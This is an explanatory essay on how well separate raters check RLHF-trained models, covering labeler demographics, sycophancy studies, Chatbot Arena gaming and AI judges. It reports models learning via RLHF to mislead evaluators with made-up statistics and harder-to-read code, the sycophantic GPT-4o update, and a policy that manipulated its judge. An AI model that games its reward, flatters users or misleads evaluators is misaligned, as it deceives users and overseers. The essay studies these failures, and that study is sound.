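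### Whom the vendors supplied

OpenAI's survey also asked labelers who they were. The published percentages for nationality fit 18 answers:

| Nationality | Reported share | Implied number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% | 4 |
| Bangladeshi | 22% | 4 |
| American | 17% | 3 |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each | 1 each |

About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. OpenAI reports no such figures for the held-out labelers as a group. It hired them through the same vendors, so they may well have been similar.

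The makeup of a labeling team can affect a model's win rate without creating a gap between training and held-out labelers. Suppose 40% of Americans prefer the more formal of two answers, compared with 70% of people elsewhere. In a team that is 17% American, 65% of labelers will prefer it, and a second team with the same makeup will give the same result. But among users who are 60% American, only 52% will prefer it, so a model that gives the more formal answer would win clearly with both teams and nearly tie with the users.

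These percentages are invented, and the actual differences could be larger or smaller. The contentment result in the earlier study of facial expressions shows how large they can get. But judging faces differs from comparing answers, and the people in that study had less guidance than OpenAI gave its labelers.

OpenAI may have reduced such differences, or at least hidden them, by instructing labelers to be "sensitive to internationality" and not to assume, for instance, that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the US president.

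It is hard to predict from nationality alone how the labelers' tastes would have influenced the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Santy and colleagues' finding that language datasets and models align best with people who are Western, white, college-educated and young. InstructGPT's respondents were mostly young and college-educated, but fewer than a third described themselves as white. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note that people within one culture differ greatly in how they express emotion and offer support.

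To detect this kind of bias, a developer would have to recruit some of its held-out labelers from other countries or through other vendors, give everyone the same pairs and instructions, and report a win rate for each group. Each group would need more than a few people so that its results could be analyzed separately.

Language also limits the check. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues usually told labelers to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, but some labelers used a translation service for simple prompts in languages they did not speak. A labeler relying on translation may notice that a French story is about the wrong animal, but probably not that it is badly written. Adding more English-speaking labelers from the same vendors would not fix this.

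### Is following the developer's instructions a bias?

A developer could object that labelers are supposed to follow its instructions. If OpenAI wants answers to correct false premises, and both groups of labelers reward answers that do, then their agreement is a success. Whether this objection works depends on the labelers' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles.

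Labelers may extend the developer's own judgment to cases that it has no time to decide itself. They may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that the developer should accept their decision because of whom they represent, even if it disagrees. Agreement between training and held-out labelers means something different in each case:

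| Labelers' role | What agreement between the groups suggests | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Both groups apply the instructions in a similar way | Compare their choices with the developer's own |
| Evidence about facts | The answer is probably right, if their errors are independent | Ask experts or use verified answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community would probably agree, if both groups resemble it | Survey a representative sample |
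| Authority | Two panels reached the same decision | Ask whether the panels represent the public |

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category, partly because OpenAI screened its labelers for agreement with the researchers. On this view, the labelers' job is to imitate the developer, so an unrepresentative team of labelers is not a problem in itself. The objection is then largely right, and rewarding what OpenAI asked for is not a bias.

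But the hedging is a counterexample to this objection. The researchers asked for humility, the labelers apparently rewarded it, and the researchers considered the result a mistake. A developer's instructions can differ from the choices it would make if it saw the answers, so two groups of labelers can follow the same instructions and agree perfectly while both depart from the developer's judgment. To check for this, the researchers would have to judge a sample of the finished model's answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote them.

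Researchers who judge their own models have a stake in the result. Ziegler and colleagues routinely judged their models' outputs during the project because they trusted themselves to do so honestly, but they were uneasy about publishing those judgments and included only the accuracy counts for the summaries.

If labelers provide evidence about facts, their majority answer should become more reliable as more labelers are added, provided each judges independently and is more often right than wrong. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne refers to. If 25 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time. But if a shared shortcut makes each person right only 40% of the time on a certain kind of question, the majority is right just 15% of the time, and adding more people who use the shortcut makes it worse. A held-out group that uses the same shortcut would usually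 confirm the wrong answer.

Coyne advises against using agreement among labelers as a measure of quality when the labelers stand in for a community. People in a community often disagree, so a good sample of them should too. High agreement within InstructGPT's two groups of labelers is therefore not evidence that either group represented the model's users.

The authority view has the strictest requirements. Coyne argues that labelers could have authority only if the developer chose them at random or as a representative sample of the public, and agreed to be bound by their decisions. OpenAI did neither, so a second group from the same vendors would have had no more right than the first to decide for everyone else.

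OpenAI told labelers to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but Coyne objects that a labeler could take "harmless" to mean harmless by the standards of OpenAI, the public or the labeler. If training and held-out labelers interpreted the word differently, they could produce similar win rates while judging answers by different standards.

Coyne recommends collecting judgments about each quality separately, with different labelers and instructions where necessary. A developer can reasonably impose its own taste in the tone of answers, and held-out labelers from the same vendor are enough to check whether the model has learned it. Checking whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine requires people with medical knowledge, and judging whether a joke is offensive requires people from the community that will hear it. Coyne would leave some political questions, such as whether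 a model should say who won a disputed election, to a representative panel.

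## Errors that fresh human raters also make

Held-out labelers who are hired through another vendor and given new instructions will still share some weaknesses with the training labelers. Most people find long, confident answers convincing and like being praised, and few can spot a mistake in a subject they don't know. To show that such a weakness causes errors, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on readers' impressions, such as an answer key.

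### Confident answers from weaker models

In 2023, several groups trained smaller, openly available models to copy ChatGPT's answers, and early ratings suggested that the copies were nearly as good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training models of up to 13 billion parameters, including Meta's LLaMA, on ChatGPT answers collected mostly from the web.

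Seventy-one Mechanical Turk labelers, none of whom had a role in training the models, compared ChatGPT's answers with an imitation model's on 255 new prompts. Three labelers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer. The majority rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

The models did much worse on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with known answers. Imitation lowered the score of the 13-billion-parameter model, and it brought no improvement on the researchers' tests of general knowledge and coding either. It mainly changed the style of the answers:

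| | LLaMA before imitation | LLaMA after imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a list where ChatGPT had used one | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Wrote a summary paragraph where ChatGPT had | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Had an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions score (13-billion-parameter model) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

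ChatGPT's own figures for lists, summaries and length are below 100% or 1 because they compare two of its answers to the same prompt.

In one example, the researchers asked ChatGPT and the imitation model how one family of reinforcement-learning algorithms improves on an older algorithm. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout, but a labeler would have to know the subject to notice the errors.

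Gudibande and colleagues trained these models by imitation rather than RLHF, so their results are evidence about the labelers but not about the effects of RLHF. That evidence is limited because the labelers rated overall quality on one set of prompts, while the benchmarks tested knowledge on others. A model can get better at writing letters and worse at trivia, so the drop from 20 to 15 does not prove that labelers approved false statements. Later researchers asked people directly whether an answer was correct.

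### What length and a confident tone do

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length and confidence of explanations separately. They recruited 179 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. None of the participants had helped to train the models. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers.

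Each answer came in nine versions, one for each combination of the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and explanation length (long, short or none). Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

People trusted an answer more when it came with a longer explanation, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measured how likely a participant was to rate a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 0.50 by guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored about 0.75 or higher.

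A confident tone also raised people's trust, even though tone in this experiment was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Trusting a confident speaker makes sense if they sound sure only when they are right. When the researchers looked only at cases where the tone matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In RLHF, labelers who reward confidence may teach a model to sound sure all the time, and readers could then no longer use its tone to judge whether an answer is correct.

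The experiment didn't hold content perfectly fixed. A longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, and the unsure versions sometimes explained why the answer might be wrong. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old now.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, used answers from GPT-5. They asked 24 people, most of whom did analytical work in their jobs, to judge its answers to 15 reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the final conclusion and left the reasoning alone, so a careful reader could have noticed that the two did not fit. Their statistical model gave these estimates of how often people judged correctly, with 95% intervals in brackets:

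| Length of answer | Wrong answers that people caught | Right answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13 to 42%) | 72% (53 to 85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36 to 71%) | 81% (72 to 88%) |
| Long | 31% (17 to 49%) | 80% (54 to 93%) |

The advantage of medium length may not be real. Each question came with an answer of only one length, so the medium-length answers may have contained errors that were easier to spot. There were also only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length. The low detection rates overall are more informative, because people missed most of the errors in short and long answers even though they knew their task was to judge correctness.

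### Persuasive mistakes after RLHF

If people miss errors this often, training on their approval could teach a model to make errors that are even harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

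They trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments in an earlier study and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The researchers then hired 35 native English speakers on Upwork to evaluate the answers and 10 engineering and computer-science students to evaluate the programs. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers checked the verdicts on answers against a key that several people produced without a time limit, and the verdicts on programs against an average of 34 tests per program.

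The 35 Upwork evaluators had apparently supplied none of the judgments behind either reward model, so they were effectively held-out labelers. The students were less independent of the programming reward, because Wen and colleagues modeled that reward on the evaluators' own habits after a pilot in which their subjects mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
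|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier human judgments | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. A developer who saw only the approval figures would have concluded that the models had improved. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

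Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people could not have caused the increase. A majority vote would not have helped with the questions, because after RLHF the evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers.

In programming, the evaluators also agreed with each other more than with the full set of tests. The correlation between two evaluators' verdicts was 0.63, and the correlation between their verdicts and the programs' correctness was 0.49. Their agreement therefore overstated how often they were right.

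Wen and colleagues describe how the trained models misled people. The question-answering model made up statistics and quotations, and it gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the program from before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the dataset's.

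Time pressure probably contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. They might have caught more errors with more time. But Wen and colleagues had already dropped 10 of the 45 people they first hired, mainly those who did badly in practice or simply agreed with the model, so unscreened labelers might have done worse.

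### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that flaws in the setup could explain much of the effect. The reward models for the question-answering task were not given the passages, so they could not assess whether an answer was right. The policy usually received only the first few hundred tokens of a passage. In the critics' check, GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the questions. Training under these conditions could therefore make the policy's answers more convincing, with little chance of making them more accurate.

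The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving the reward model and the policy the full passages. They also switched the policy to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they trained the newer model without the full passages, its accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

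Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task they found a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. They report that the original researchers said the limits were deliberate, because human judges often work with incomplete information too. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions these limits, and that a developer training a real model would try to avoid them.

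This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it has less bearing on whether new people can catch a misleading model. Whatever caused the policy to argue as it did, 35 people who had not contributed to its training data accepted most of its wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. A held-out group would therefore be poor protection against such a model, though we don't know how often normal training produces one.

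### The GPT-4o update that test users liked

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example from a product that hundreds of millions of people used. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effects of these changes.

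Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users in an A/B test. It tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the new version, and most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good too.

The expert testers who had doubts were experienced staff who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it specifically, and their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model needed to pass before release, and it gave favorable numbers more weight than the testers' vague concerns.

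The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model.

The A/B test resembled a held-out check because most of the users in it had probably supplied few or no ratings for training. OpenAI does not say whether any of them had, but the test group was small and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Their approval is evidence that the model also appealed to people whose ratings had not shaped it.

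The test did not show that the model met the Model Spec, or that people would still like it after a week. It also relied partly on the same kind of thumbs rating OpenAI had used in training. If people tend to press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, this raises both the training reward and the test result. In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

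A ChatGPT user who asks about a business plan is the person the model flatters, while a paid labeler usually reads a prompt that someone else wrote. Labelers may therefore enjoy the praise less and see more easily that the plan is bad. Chandna and colleagues also regard training on users' feedback as importantly different from training on paid labelers' feedback. The GPT-4o episode is stronger evidence about new users than about new labelers.

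### How much flattery people like

Several experiments have since varied how agreeable a model is and asked new people to rate it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, whether they read about an imagined situation or talked to the model. The researchers tested traits such as gender, agreeableness and experience with AI, and found none that changed the effect. A developer who replaced one group of raters with another would therefore probably have seen the same preference. The study's independent standard was what participants intended to do afterward, and by that standard the sycophantic model did harm.

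Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. They let the mildly sycophantic version raise concerns gently, and told the strongly sycophantic one to put agreement ahead of the facts. The baseline version got no special instructions.

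All four versions scored between 53 and 54% on a general-knowledge benchmark, but they differed in accuracy when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer. At the end of such conversations, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people from Prolific to one of the versions. Each person discussed three topics, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, and rated the model from 1 to 5. The objective version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective version also scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

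The discussion topics had no answer key, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate conversations. The raters therefore had no chance to see that the version they rated lower was more reliable elsewhere, so their ratings don't show that they preferred false answers. A developer who chose a model by these ratings would still have rejected the most accurate one.

However, neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the baseline, possibly because the baseline was already quite agreeable. On one benchmark, the baseline sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, while a neutral model would do so 50% of the time.

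People can also dislike too much flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes an experiment with replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants rated supportive but balanced replies the warmest, and in most conditions they rated openly flattering replies less warm. They also noticed the change, since their sycophancy ratings rose most sharply between those two levels.

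In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants thought an overly agreeable model was insincere or manipulative, and they trusted it less. Others took its agreement as real support for their ideas, especially when its tone was neutral. People may therefore find sycophancy harder to notice when a model calmly adopts their opinion than when it compliments them heavily.

Together, these experiments suggest that held-out raters would catch a model that flatters everyone extravagantly, but would be less likely to catch one that agrees slightly too often, because they like being agreed with. Training on human ratings tends to push a policy toward this milder behavior, which raters approve of most.

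### When a preference is not an error

People can have good reasons to like clear formatting or a friendly tone. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a discouraged student may keep working after some kind words. The labelers who praised the imitation models had good reasons as well as bad ones, since the models often failed to follow instructions before imitation and mostly stayed on task afterward.

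Whether a preference counts as an error depends partly on what the raters had to judge. Steyvers and colleagues asked for the probability that an answer was correct, so people who gave a higher probability because of useless extra text were mistaken. If the researchers had asked which explanation people would rather read, preferring the longer one would have been a matter of taste. The evidence from Wen and colleagues and from Friedman and colleagues is also strong because their evaluators had to say whether an output was correct, and those judgments could be checked against an answer key or a set of tests.

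Respect is different, because no answer key can show that a person was wrong about feeling disrespected. If a company wants its model to make customers feel respected, low ratings for the objective version are a real failure. Accuracy under pressure may also matter little for some tasks. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people revise emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, with help from the four versions. A language model graded the final emails. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, the average scores for the four versions differed by less than 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

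A developer therefore needs to state its standard before it sees the ratings. Otherwise it can dismiss any preference it dislikes as a bias and accept the rest as what people want. It also needs a way to measure whether its models meet that standard. OpenAI had already written that its models should not be sycophantic, but it did not test for sycophancy before it released the update.

A model may also be able to satisfy both standards. The objective version disagreed with people more often and also sounded different, so Naveed and Fain could not tell which difference lowered its ratings. A researcher could find out by randomly assigning people to rate one of three replies: a blunt correction, the same correction in a warm tone, or a warm reply that agrees with the user's mistake. If people liked the warm correction as much as the warm agreement, the developer could train for a friendly tone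 without giving up accuracy. If they still preferred the agreement, they would be rewarding the mistake itself.

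## How separate raters have been used since InstructGPT

Since InstructGPT, developers have evaluated their models using paid labelers, votes from the public and other language models. Some of these raters had no part in a model's training, but others came from the same pool as the training labelers or stopped being independent when developers began learning from their ratings.

### Labelers from the training pool

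OpenAI kept its graders less separate in a later project, CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to review code written by ChatGPT and describe any mistakes. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

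To evaluate CriticGPT, contractors compared critiques by CriticGPT, ChatGPT and people, without knowing which was which. The contractors came from the same pool that had supplied training data for both models and written the human critiques. OpenAI made sure only that nobody rated their own critiques.

This rule addresses a bias that appeared during training. When contractors ranked their own bug descriptions alongside the model's critiques, they usually rated their own descriptions more highly than independent contractors did. But that bias favors the human critiques, so it makes CriticGPT look worse. The rule doesn't address the problem that InstructGPT's held-out labelers were meant to detect. If contractors in the pool liked long critiques, CriticGPT could have learned to write them, and other contractors from the pool would have rated those critiques highly.

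The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues also showed raters the description of the inserted bug and asked whether each critique had caught it. This measure depends less on taste, because even a rater who likes CriticGPT's style will find it hard to credit it with a bug it never mentioned. CriticGPT did much better on it than the human reviewers, who had taken a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Long critiques catch more bugs partly because they raise more points, so the researchers separately asked about invented bugs and trivial complaints.

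The known bugs also protect against biases that labelers share, which new labelers cannot do. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless, and other people from the same pool might well have missed them too.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a single group of labelers for both training and evaluation. The researchers tested 34 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. These labelers supplied the comparisons for training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF, and labelers then compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model's win rate was 44% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 55% after RLHF. ChatGPT scored only 53%, which the researchers call surprising. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and they think the labelers preferred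 longer ones.

Dubois and colleagues also trained a policy on GPT-4's choices instead of the labelers'. Human labelers preferred its outputs 50% of the time, five points less than for the policy trained on human choices, and the researchers describe this difference as a performance gap relative to training on real human judgments. But the labelers who judged both policies came from the group that had trained one of them, so some of the gap could come from the human-trained policy being judged by its own trainers. Labelers who had no part in training either policy could have shown how much.

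### Votes from the public

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, gives developers a much larger pool of outside raters. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits the same Bradley–Terry formula reward models use, but gives each model one score across all prompts. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the leaderboard.

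Unlike InstructGPT's held-out labelers, Arena voters write their own prompts, so they don't have to guess what a customer wanted, and they judge by their own standards rather than a developer's instructions. But they choose to visit the site and don't represent the public. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, note that the site's users lean toward software developers, and that a released sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

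In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted their LMArena results. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, which ranked second. The standard release ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

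The drop from 2nd to 32nd suggests how far a developer can move a model up the ranking by customizing it for people's preferences. It does not measure disagreement between two groups of raters, because the same crowd judged two different models. The number of places exaggerates the difference, since neighboring models often have nearly equal scores.

### Adjusting the ranking for style

LMArena also tried to separate the effect of an answer's style from the rest of its appeal. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

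P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For length, z is based on the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers. That ratio is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Fitting β and γ together estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

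After adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji count to the adjustment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Maverick fell again. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings and about zero for emojis. Maverick's emojis may therefore have mattered less than the length and cheerfulness of its answers.

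These adjustments cannot prove that voters were wrong to prefer a longer answer. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be more useful, and the formula attributes the effect of both to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomized trials in which researchers would vary length directly. The adjusted ranking is still a useful check for developers, because a model that drops far may owe much of its score to style.

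### When voters stop being held out

A voter who has never rated a model can still be a poor independent check on it, because its developer can use earlier votes to choose or train it. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test variants anonymously and publish only the one it preferred.

The highest score among several variants tends to be too high, even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, or a 95% margin of about ±20. The best of two equal variants will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

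LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these two scores lie within each other's margins of error. That is true, but selection can turn such a chance difference into a higher published score. LMArena has a stronger objection to the paper's simulations, some of which show gains of around 100 points. It says the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread between variants, which determines the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which corresponds to winning 51.6% of the time instead of 50%. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the arena.

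LMArena points out that fresh votes remove inflation due to chance. Under the 2026 rules, developers can still test several variants privately, but a score that includes pre-release votes stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

New votes do not remove the effect of choosing a variant for a trait that voters really like. If a developer picks the most cheerful of 27 variants because it won the most votes, the next thousand voters will probably like it too. LMArena's operators see this as a benefit, telling The Decoder that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". They are right if the developer wants to please people like arena voters. But if it wants accurate answers, more votes may not reveal a problem, because the new voters may share the bias toward cheerfulness that got the variant selected.

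Training on arena data goes further. Arena shares conversation data with developers whose unreleased models it tests, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all arena data. To see how much such data could help, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with different shares of it:

| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
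|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users, but didn't improve results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. LMArena objects that a language model, GPT-4o, decided these wins, so the experiment doesn't show how much the data would raise a score based on human votes. The gain could also come from familiarity with arena-style prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

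A model trained on arena votes can still be judged by a new voter every time, but these voters come from the same population as those it was trained on. OpenAI's five-fold test of reward models was similar, because the held-out labelers belonged to the same team as the training labelers. A high arena score for such a model is evidence that arena users in general like its responses, but weaker evidence that other people would.

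### A second AI judge

Many developers now use a language model instead of labelers to make the training judgments. The equivalent of a held-out labeler is then a judge model that was not used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one judge and scored them with another.

They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each small judge and had both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b score the results on new prompts. The agreement figures in the table below come from before policy training and use Krippendorff's alpha, which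 corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement:

| Small judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Training judge's final scores | gpt-oss-120b's final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Near the maximum | Low, after an early rise |
| 4 billion parameters, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Near the maximum | High |
| 8 billion parameters, reasons but never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | High | Low |

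All three judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on ordinary answers, so this agreement did not predict how a policy trained against them would turn out. In the first and third cases, the second judge's scores revealed overoptimization that the training judge's scores had not.

In the second case, a Llama 3.1 8B policy wrote text that manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The researchers discovered this only when they read its answers, and they found it consistently in the more than 100 they inspected. The same policy also did well on ArenaHard, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a Google model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, higher than the much stronger Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on harder prompts. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks to reach 86.2% on the harder prompts.

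The gpt-oss-120b judge was not fully held out, because the small judges had learned from its scores. The table suggests that this relationship mattered. Tricks that worked on a small judge also worked on gpt-oss-120b only when the small judge had learned from that model's reasoning as well as its scores. GPT-4.1 was more independent, since it had no role in the experiment's training, but it also comes from OpenAI. A judge from another company might have done better or made the same mistake.

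Mathematics provides a clearer test because researchers can check the answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies trained against a fixed AI judge passed its checks increasingly often, while their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers. A developer who compared only the judges' pass rates could have mistaken their agreement for progress.

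Humans can serve as the separate raters for a policy trained on AI feedback. Dubois and colleagues trained a policy on choices from 13 simulated labelers, which were OpenAI models given different prompts. When the simulated labelers judged the outputs, the SFT model had a win rate of 36.7% and the trained policy 46.8%. When human labelers judged them, the SFT model had a win rate of 44% and the trained policy 43%. The researchers had reversed a quarter of the simulated choices to imitate human inconsistency, which may have made training less effective, but the policy still gained ten points with the simulated labelers and none with the human ones.

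### How many independent judges are in a panel?

A developer could ask several AI judges and accept their majority verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much this helps. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, one of the datasets Geva and colleagues studied. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority.

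The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli used the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to labelers who work in clusters. Counted as one cluster, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly more than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of pairs.

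The same correlation shows why a second judge may miss what a training judge has missed. If both judges are wrong a fraction e of the time, and their errors have a correlation of φ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

e + φ(1 − e).

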